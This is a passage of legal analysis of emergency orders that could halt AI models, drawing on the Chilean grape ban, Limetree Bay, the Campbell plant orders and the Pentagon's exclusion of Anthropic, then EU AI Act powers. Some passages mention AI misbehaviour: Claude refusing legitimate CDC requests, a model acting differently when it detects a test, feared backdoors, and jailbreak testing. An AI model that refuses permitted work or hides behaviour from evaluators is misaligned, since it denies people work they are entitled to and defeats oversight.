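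The FDA began admitting inspected fruit again within about a week, but the harvest was perishable. *The Grapes of Wrath*, a law review article, describes severe hardship in Chile and criticises the testing. The growers' side argued that most cyanide injected in Chile would have disappeared during the voyage, which suggested a laboratory error. Inspectors found no other poisoned fruit. But Congress's auditors concluded in a 1990 review that the FDA had acted on sound evidence, and nobody has proved where the cyanide came from.

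Growers, exporters and importers sued the US government for negligent testing. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over federal employees' carelessness, but it exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, even if officials abuse their discretion. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, dismissed the case under that exemption. Even assuming the laboratory had been negligent, the court reasoned, the losses came from the FDA commissioner's policy decision to ban the fruit. It also reasoned that if plaintiffs could avoid the exemption by attacking the facts behind a decision, they could sue over almost any decision.

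Six judges dissented in *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States*. Roth argued that the exemption should not protect careless laboratory work when the commissioner expected scientists to follow recognised methods and planned to act on their results. Her distinction is persuasive, because how to test a grape is not a policy question. But the majority was right that nearly every emergency order relies on hurried fact-finding, so her rule would produce many lawsuits. After the FDA warned consumers about tomatoes during a 2008 salmonella outbreak, a South Carolina grower sued for about $15 million. According to the grower's petition, *Seaside Farms* (2017), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit under the same exemption.

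The best protection against this kind of mistake is a second test by a different laboratory and an order no wider than the evidence. The FDA had a reported problem with two grapes and also banned peaches and plums. It had some reason to, since the caller had threatened fruit in general, but it could have released the other fruit before the grapes. For an AI system, officials could restrict only the function that failed a test while a second team repeats the test.

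Congress could also make the second test compulsory. The exemption covers permitted choices, and skipping a step that the law requires is not one. The Supreme Court allowed a suit on that basis in 1988, over a polio vaccine that an agency had allegedly licensed without the required test data. After *Fisher*, Congress would be wise to state that a company can recover losses from an order issued without the second test.

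### A 60-day order with a permanent effect: Limetree Bay

The Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, restarted in February 2021 after years out of use. Within weeks its flare, which burns off waste gas, sprayed oil over nearby homes. The oil contaminated at least 70 rainwater cisterns, according to E&E News' *Troubled refinery bankrupt after EPA shutdown*. More accidents followed, and residents said the fumes made them ill.

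On May 13 the company told the EPA that it would voluntarily stop processing for an unspecified period. The next day the agency ordered it to stop, citing an "imminent risk to public health", according to Inside Climate News' *Citing an ‘Imminent’ Health Threat, the EPA Orders Temporary Shut Down*. It was the fourth time the EPA had used this power under the Clean Air Act. The company had to audit its equipment and submit a plan to fix it. The Justice Department notes that the EPA could have let the refinery restart before the 60 days were up if it consulted local regulators and decided that restarting was safe.

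In June the company said it would close the refinery indefinitely and lay off more than 250 workers. On July 12, a day before the order was due to expire, the government sued to keep the refinery shut and the company filed for bankruptcy. The company also signed an agreement, with no fixed end date, that required it to give the EPA 90 days' notice, set up air monitoring, and remove any imminent and substantial danger before restarting. The Department of Justice added that any restart needed the EPA's prior approval. The refinery's owners had spent billions of dollars reviving it, and it later sold for about $62 million.

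The order probably did not cause the bankruptcy by itself. The refinery was already in financial trouble and had stopped operating before the EPA acted. But under the order, the company could no longer decide when to start earning again, which matters a great deal to lenders. The EPA also had a strong case, since oil had fallen into people's drinking water. Even a justified order can do more harm than its stated length suggests.

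A small AI developer faces the same risk. If it has $45 million in cash and spends $1 million a day, a 60-day order that stops its revenue will bankrupt it on day 45. Officials should therefore ask on the first day how long the company can survive. They should finish reviewing its fix well before the money runs out, or let it restore a safe part of the service sooner. They should not allow a dangerous model back into service to save the company, but they can avoid bankrupting it by taking too long to review its repair plan.

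### An emergency that keeps being renewed: the Campbell plant

The J.H. Campbell plant, a large coal-fired power station in Michigan, was due to close on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacement power, and state regulators had approved the plan. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department compel power generation in an emergency. Such an order lasts up to 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. This order kept a plant running instead of stopping one, but like a typical emergency order, it took effect before objections were heard.

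By November 2026 the department had issued seven orders for Campbell, which together cover about 630 days. The last runs to February 12, 2027. The department has also used this power on other plants. Utility Dive counted six plants, all but one coal-fired, and found that the department had not let any of the orders lapse.

Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first order. They first had to ask the Department of Energy to reconsider, and it replied on September 8, after the order had expired, in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025). The second order ran until November 19, and the department answered objections to it on January 21, 2026. Challengers can go to court if the department does not respond within 30 days, so the delay did not block the lawsuit, but it made asking the department to reconsider useless as a way to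 stop the order. The D.C. Circuit put the suits over later orders on hold while it considered the first, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

The government argued that demand for electricity was growing while plants that can run at any time were closing, and that it should not have to wait for a blackout, when a closed plant would be no help. This is a serious argument, and it resembles the case for stopping an AI developer before it publishes a model's weights. The challengers replied that an emergency is sudden and needs an immediate response, and that ordinary planning should deal with a gradual rise in risk.

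On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the challengers in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Pillard wrote that the department may use this power only if an electricity shortage threatens serious harm, the response cannot wait, and it has to come from the department rather than the states. She relied partly on the states' long-standing control over power plants. That reasoning would not apply to AI models, which the states do not license. Her reading of "emergency" as something that requires immediate action is more useful to an AI developer, particularly one facing the third or fourth renewal of an emergency order.

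The Department of Energy issued the seventh order two months after it lost in court. Its *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) maintains that the original emergency conditions "persist" and cites a new federal assessment of winter risks. A group of states led by West Virginia had asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The court has since rejected the department's own bid to overturn it, Howland (2026) reported on December 8 in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*. But the ruling struck down only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, so challengers still need a court to set aside the current one.

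### Why an expired order may escape review

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. If an order has expired, a judge may dismiss the case as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything. Both sides in the Campbell case asked the court to use an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains. The exception has two requirements:

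1. The order is too short for a court to finish reviewing it in time. The D.C. Circuit usually accepts this for anything under two years.
2. The same challenger can reasonably expect to face the same kind of order again.

A 45-day order against an AI model would easily meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet if the order was a one-off. Suppose an agency shuts down a model because of one jailbreak, the developer fixes it, and the order expires. A court might well conclude that those facts will not recur, and so never rule on whether the order was lawful.

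A company is in a better position if officials withdraw the order during a lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List after he sued, and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because that statement did not rule out listing him again for the same reasons. Officials who withdraw an AI order to avoid a ruling may have to show that they will not reissue it.

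Congress could solve most of the problem by treating a renewal on similar facts as part of the original order. A company could then challenge every renewal in one lawsuit, and a ruling in its favour would end whichever order was in force at the time.

### How an order should end

| Law | First limit | What keeps the restriction going |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | 60 days | The government sues, which adds 14 days, and a judge can add more |
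| Federal Power Act | 90 days | The Energy Secretary issues a new order |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 45 days provisional, 90 days final | Commerce renews the final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | None | Nothing, because the order has no end date |

An automatic expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can renew it alone. The Clean Air Act has the best arrangement of the four, because after 60 days the government has to justify the restriction to a judge. The 14 extra days prevent a dangerous plant from restarting merely because the court is busy. An AI law could copy this arrangement and also require the agency to present evidence gathered since the first order.

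Whoever wants to change when an order ends should bear the burden of proof. An agency that wants to extend an order past its expiry date should have to prove that the danger still exists. A company that wants the order lifted early should have to prove that its fix works, since its engineers built the fix and can demonstrate it. The Limetree agreement put the whole burden on the company and set no date for shifting it to the agency. That is tolerable for a refinery with known faults, because engineers can agree on whether a flare works. It would be much harsher on an AI developer, because nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous behaviour left.

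The condition for lifting an emergency order has to be something testers can measure. Suppose officials require evidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. The attempts have to be varied, because repeating one blocked attack 3,000 times would not show whether other attacks work. Criminals will also invent methods the testers did not think of, so the order could end in stages, with full access returning only after a few weeks of monitored use.

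### Should a wrongly stopped company be paid?

The fairness argument for compensation is strong in the Chilean case, because the growers had done nothing wrong and the ban protected American consumers at their expense. Compensation can also make people more willing to report danger. The Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys to stop bird flu, so a farmer who finds a sick flock has less reason to hide it. A developer that expected some payment might likewise be quicker to report a frightening test result.

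The main argument against compensation is that it could make agencies act too late. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will cause $5 billion of harm unless officials shut it down, and the shutdown would cost its developer $200 million (the numbers are invented). The shutdown prevents an expected $500 million of harm, so officials should order it. But if the agency must pay the developer whenever the danger turns out not to be real, it faces an expected bill of $180 million and receives nothing for the harm it prevents, which gives it a financial reason to wait.

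Until 1988, the EPA had to compensate owners of existing stock when it suspended a pesticide as an imminent hazard and then cancelled it, even though the cancellation confirmed that the product was too dangerous to sell. The cost could fall on the EPA's own budget, which gave the agency a financial reason to leave hazardous products on the market. Congress then largely ended payments to manufacturers but kept them for farmers and other users. The same division would suit AI, because a hospital that has paid for a model is less responsible for its faults than the company that built it.

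When someone else pays for an emergency order, the agency no longer has to fear the cost, but it also loses that reason for restraint. Campbell's owner can seek to recover its costs from electricity customers across the Midwest, and Danis (2026) points out in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that they will pay even if a court overturns the orders. The costs had passed $248 million by June 2026, or $642,000 a day, according to company filings cited in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026). By November the owner said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, as Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The Energy Department pays none of this from its own budget, so it loses no money by renewing the orders.

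A limited right to payment would be a reasonable compromise. A company could recover direct losses, such as refunds to customers, if officials skipped a required step like the repeat test, but not if a careful forecast turned out to be wrong. The money could come from a general government fund, with a cap, and the agency would have to report each payment to Congress. Officials would then have little reason to fear an honest mistake, though a company like Limetree could still run out of cash long before any payment arrived.

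## A full case: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain before hearing the company's side. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in September.

The dispute is about what the government buys rather than public safety, and nobody ordered Anthropic to take its AI model, Claude, off the market. A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, since it can usually choose another supplier, and judges are especially reluctant to overrule the military during a conflict. The case therefore offers little guidance on how dangerous a public chatbot must be before officials can shut it down. It is more useful on questions of notice, evidence and motive, because a company fighting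 a shutdown would raise much the same arguments.

### How a contract dispute became a security risk

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target by itself. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

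That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implies that Claude is too risky to use, which is hard to reconcile with forcing Anthropic to supply it because the Pentagon can't do without it.

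Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, that no military contractor could do any business with it, and that the decision was final.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, did not write the four-page memo justifying the designation until Monday, March 2. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed the company about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

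### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that let him exclude suppliers who pose a "supply chain risk". The laws define that risk differently and give the supplier different rights.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
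| Notice to the supplier first | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an "urgent national security interest" justifies delay |
| Milder measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available and explain this to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

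Under section 4713, an agency head can skip prior notice only after determining that an urgent national security interest requires using the power immediately. The agency must still give the supplier notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable after addressing" the urgent interest.

Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government instead. Lin thought this made sense because Congress was worried about foreign saboteurs, who generally have no due process rights. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. But Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment of Anthropic. His office said it had taken over this work for AI, though nobody had changed the regulations, so Lin found a violation. The rule matters here because someone who has spent months arguing with a company over a contract is badly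 placed to judge whether it is a threat.

Because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713, Anthropic had to fight one dispute in two places.

### Two hundred days

Most of the dates below come from the D.C. Circuit docket and Lin's order. The March 19 and June 3 dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and the July 30 hearing date comes from the legal publication Lawfare.

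| Date in 2026 | Days since filing | California (section 3252) | Washington (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 0 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| March 11 | 2 | | Anthropic asks for a stay |
| March 19 | 10 | | The Pentagon sends a fuller notice with its supporting documents |
| March 26 | 17 | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| April 2 | 24 | The government appeals | |
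| April 8 | 30 | | The court refuses a stay and expedites the case |
| May 19 | 71 | | The judges hear argument |
| June 3 | 86 | | Hegseth refuses to reconsider |
| July 30 | 143 | Lin hears argument on final judgment | |
| August 27 | 171 | Lin rules for Anthropic | |
| September 25 | 200 | | The court rules 2–1 for the government |
| October 13 | 218 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Even with expedited review, the D.C. Circuit took 170 days to rule after refusing the stay, including 129 after the argument. Some of that delay came from the Pentagon's late reconsideration. Hegseth's refusal on June 3 led to a second petition, which the court joined to the first, and to more written arguments, which ended on August 3. The 180-day period for removing Claude formally ended at the start of September, more than three weeks before the ruling. If Anthropic had won, it might have had to persuade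 the Pentagon to reinstall Claude after replacing it.

### Opposite answers in thirteen days

Lin's March injunction blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the government removed the labels and took steps to let its employees and contractors keep using Claude.

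Thirteen days later, the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 exclusion in force. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk quotes the order, and weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

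The two interim rulings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic had estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, which would be hard to call "contained". But Lin had already blocked the most sweeping measures, so the D.C. Circuit was weighing a smaller remaining loss.

A civilian agency that shut down a public chatbot could not count on the same result, because it would normally have no military conflict to cite and the harm would extend to everyone who relied on the chatbot.

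### The final rulings side by side

| Question | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The Pentagon had shown none | The Pentagon needed to move quickly |
| Prior notice | The Constitution required it | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Technical evidence | The Pentagon misunderstood what Anthropic could do to Claude | Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version |
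| Milder measures | Nothing showed that the Pentagon had considered any | The Secretary could prefer a clean break |
| Deference | Some, but the Pentagon had no concrete reason to fear sabotage | More than usual, because the case concerned national security |
| Retaliation | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was the cause |

### Was there an emergency?

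The government's best evidence of urgency came from a sensitive military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny, which gives the fullest account of Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in the operation. The media identified it as the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael thought the episode cast real doubt on whether Anthropic would keep its software running.

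A military that doubts whether its software will work in the next operation has good reason to act fast. But Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use. Michael did not identify anything that anyone at Anthropic had done to stop it.

The Pentagon's timetable also makes it hard to see why a hearing could not come first. Officials sometimes withhold notice because a warned target could do damage before they act, but Hegseth himself had warned Anthropic three days ahead. He also wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A long phase-out can be compatible with an emergency, as it was when regulators gave phenformin patients 90 days to change treatment. But if the Pentagon could run Claude on its systems for months, it could probably have spent a week reading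 Anthropic's reply. A short freeze on new work would have stopped contractors from building Claude into more systems in the meantime, which the government might argue was the urgent need.

In April the D.C. Circuit's judges called the meaning of "urgent" in section 4713 one of several "novel and difficult questions", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Their September ruling left open how urgent a threat must be for an agency to skip prior notice, because the majority held that even if the Pentagon had wrongly skipped it, the error was harmless.

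### Can a late hearing replace an early one?

The majority called the error harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, 15 days after the original notice. Anthropic replied, and on June 3, 91 days after the notice, Hegseth refused to reverse his decision. Since Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", the majority reasoned, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it.

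Lin held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to notify Anthropic before designating it, because the Pentagon had shown no urgency and its assessment rested on a mistake that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

The Pentagon's filings suggest that Anthropic's explanation would have changed at least the reasons for the designation. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from updated versions. The decision itself stayed the same, which supports the majority's position, since judges are reluctant to order a procedure that won't change the outcome.

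Even so, Hegseth's refusal in June is weak evidence that an earlier hearing would have been pointless. By then he had publicly called the decision final and was defending it in two courts, and people change their minds more easily before they announce a decision than after. The majority's approach also gives agencies little reason to follow the notice rule, because it lets them skip the hearing, hold one later and then cite the company's defeat as proof that the omission did no harm.

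Five weeks earlier, in *Hesai*, the same court had refused to assume that a company's answer would have made no difference. The cases differ because Hesai had never had a chance to answer the new evidence, whereas Anthropic had answered and lost. A developer under a shutdown order that takes part in a late hearing and loses therefore risks having the government use that loss against its complaint about notice, but if it stays away, a judge may decide that it gave up its chance. It should probably take part, but state in writing that it still objects to the timing and explain which facts it would have corrected earlier.

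### What Anthropic could do to Claude

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He mentioned "backdoors" but did not say how one would work. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a court declaration that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

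In the California case, the government did not dispute this explanation and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin concluded that the only complaint specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust.

The D.C. Circuit majority took the worry about future versions more seriously. In response to Anthropic's argument that it has no kill switch, the majority said that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". At the May hearing, Katsas had said that AI "three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

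Lin discussed a 2025 incident of that kind, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied or suspected malice. The incident shows that a model's restrictions can obstruct legitimate work, but it is poor evidence of sabotage.

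Both courts have a point about the technology. The Pentagon will need newer models, and it can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose training choices it distrusts. Its tests may also miss a hidden behaviour, since a model can act differently when it detects a test. These are reasons to change suppliers eventually, but they do not explain why the Pentagon had to act before hearing from Anthropic, because no new version could reach the Pentagon's systems without its testing and approval. Even Katsas's three months would have left plenty of time for notice and a reply.

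An agency could face the same problem with an ordinary AI order. Officials who fear that a developer will switch off a system remotely should first check whether the developer can. It may not be able to if customers run their own copies, and an engineer could confirm this in one phone call.

### Does a safety restriction count as manipulation?

The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "supply chain risk" in section 4713. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. It therefore focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier could be a supply chain risk without having a bad motive.

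Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" refers to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. Anthropic had openly stated its limits in a contract. Henderson also warned that whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

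The majority's best argument comes from comparing the two statutes. The older law covers acts by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers acts by "any person", which suggests that Congress wanted the newer law to cover more suppliers. Also, "maliciously" appears beside only one of the verbs, which could mean that the others don't require malice.

But the majority's definitions could cover almost any AI developer, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and that could count as acting to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" a function. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this breadth turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the court relied on a dictionary when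 Congress's own words describe different threats. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because under the majority's reading the safeguards that make a model safer for the public can count as the security risk.

Both statutes also required the Pentagon to find that no milder measure was reasonably available. Lin found only standard phrases in the record. Neither Michael's memo nor the letters to Congress named an alternative the Pentagon had considered, even though Anthropic was willing to leave and ordinary contracting rules let agencies remove a supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted "a clean break" because examining how each major contractor used Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

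That reasoning would be risky outside the military, because a regulator could say of almost any shutdown that finding a narrower measure would take time. If courts accepted this, a legal duty to consider milder measures would have little effect.

### Punishing a critic

Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public statements about AI safety were protected speech. They disagreed about whether those statements caused the exclusion.

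Lin found that they were a substantial motive for all three measures. The president had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one factor that raised the risk. The timing also supported this finding, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, but the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

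The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had said nothing publicly, and Lin held that it failed to do so. She relied partly on the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the exclusion. That inference is doubtful, because under Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic could have avoided exclusion by accepting them. Her other evidence is stronger, especially Michael's email about being close to a deal, which he sent two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat.

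In the D.C. Circuit majority's simpler account, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends a similar position. He agrees with Lin that officials cannot end court review by mentioning national security, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He had also filed a brief in Washington supporting the government.

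The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute allowed this. That instruction looks like punishment, which makes Lin's finding more convincing for the measures as a whole than for the exclusion alone.

Officials with a sound safety case against an AI company should keep the company's opinions out of the file and their posts, and should finish the assessment before they announce the decision. Lin inferred that the Pentagon wrote its reasons to fit a conclusion it had already reached, partly because Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth's post. The government also cited a news article about an internal Amodei message that was dated March 4, the day after the formal determination, so it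 could not have been a reason for a decision Hegseth had already signed.

### How much the different statutes explain

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed over definitions because they applied different statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether any person might manipulate one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law she applied.

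They explain less of the disagreement over milder measures, since both laws require the same basic finding. They also cannot fully explain the constitutional rulings, because the same First and Fifth Amendments apply in both courts. Those rulings differ partly because the courts were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors as well as a designation, so Anthropic had more at stake and a stronger case for an earlier hearing. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from one department's supply chain, after the Pentagon had reconsidered it.

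The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the Pentagon. Lin treated its changing explanations and continued negotiations with Anthropic as signs that its stated reasons were not the real ones. The majority accepted that the Pentagon was genuinely uncertain about Claude and that removing that uncertainty was the Secretary's job. Judges might well trust a civilian agency less, because the majority relied heavily on the Pentagon's responsibility for national security.

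The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for future AI orders than the trial judge's decision, which binds no other court. Later D.C. Circuit panels normally have to follow the ruling, and cases under both proposed federal AI bills would also reach that court.

Anthropic has asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

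As CCIA notes, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition of a supply chain risk. If the full court reheard the case, it could adopt her reading and rule for Anthropic without deciding when urgency allows an agency to act before hearing from the company.

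## The same steps in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already lets officials take an AI model off the market. On September 11, 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act treats AI largely as a product, so officials normally have to show both that a company broke the rules and that its system is dangerous.

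### Which regulator has the power

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the systems that companies build on them. The Commission supervises the models, and national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety in each country, supervise most systems. Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) gave the Commission's AI Office control over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Commission is therefore mainly responsible for supervising ChatGPT, while national authorities supervise a recruitment program that another company builds on the same model.

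The Commission could enforce the rules on models from August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 79, the national procedure for dangerous systems, also took effect on August 2, but the amendments postponed many of the rules it would enforce. Requirements for "high-risk" systems now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, national officials can use Article 79 mainly against breaches of transparency rules and prohibited practices. Since December 2, 2026, the prohibited practices have included AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

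Enforcement staff are scarce. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point.

### What officials have to find

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it can order changes. A separate article lets it act against a high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous.

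The EU's general market surveillance regulation, on EUR-Lex (2024), also requires authorities to stop products that present a "serious risk". A risk is serious if the likelihood and severity of the harm call for rapid intervention, "including cases where the effects of the risk are not immediate". American courts had to work out whether a danger can be imminent if the harm is years away, but the EU definition explicitly covers delayed harm. Officials still need a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and how likely it is, and they can't call a product a serious risk merely because a safer one exists.

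The main power over models is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide danger. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". This test is the vaguest even though it applies to the harshest measure, but EU law also requires every measure to be proportionate.

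The European Commission has strong powers to collect evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights and as much access as the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing. American nuclear regulators lacked that kind of access when they investigated the faulty pipe calculations in 1978.

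The AI Act is harder to apply to an unreleased model because it exempts testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could therefore have made much the same argument under EU law as it could under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A power to withdraw models from the market would also achieve little against a model that had never been released.

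### From a request to a ban

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers to reduce an EU-wide risk.

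The July 2026 implementing regulation contains the closest European equivalent to an emergency order against a model. It lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. The Commission needs both urgency caused by a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding" (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer broke the Act. For the most capable models, the second requirement may add little to the first, because their developers have a duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and an uncontrolled danger suggests that they failed to do so.

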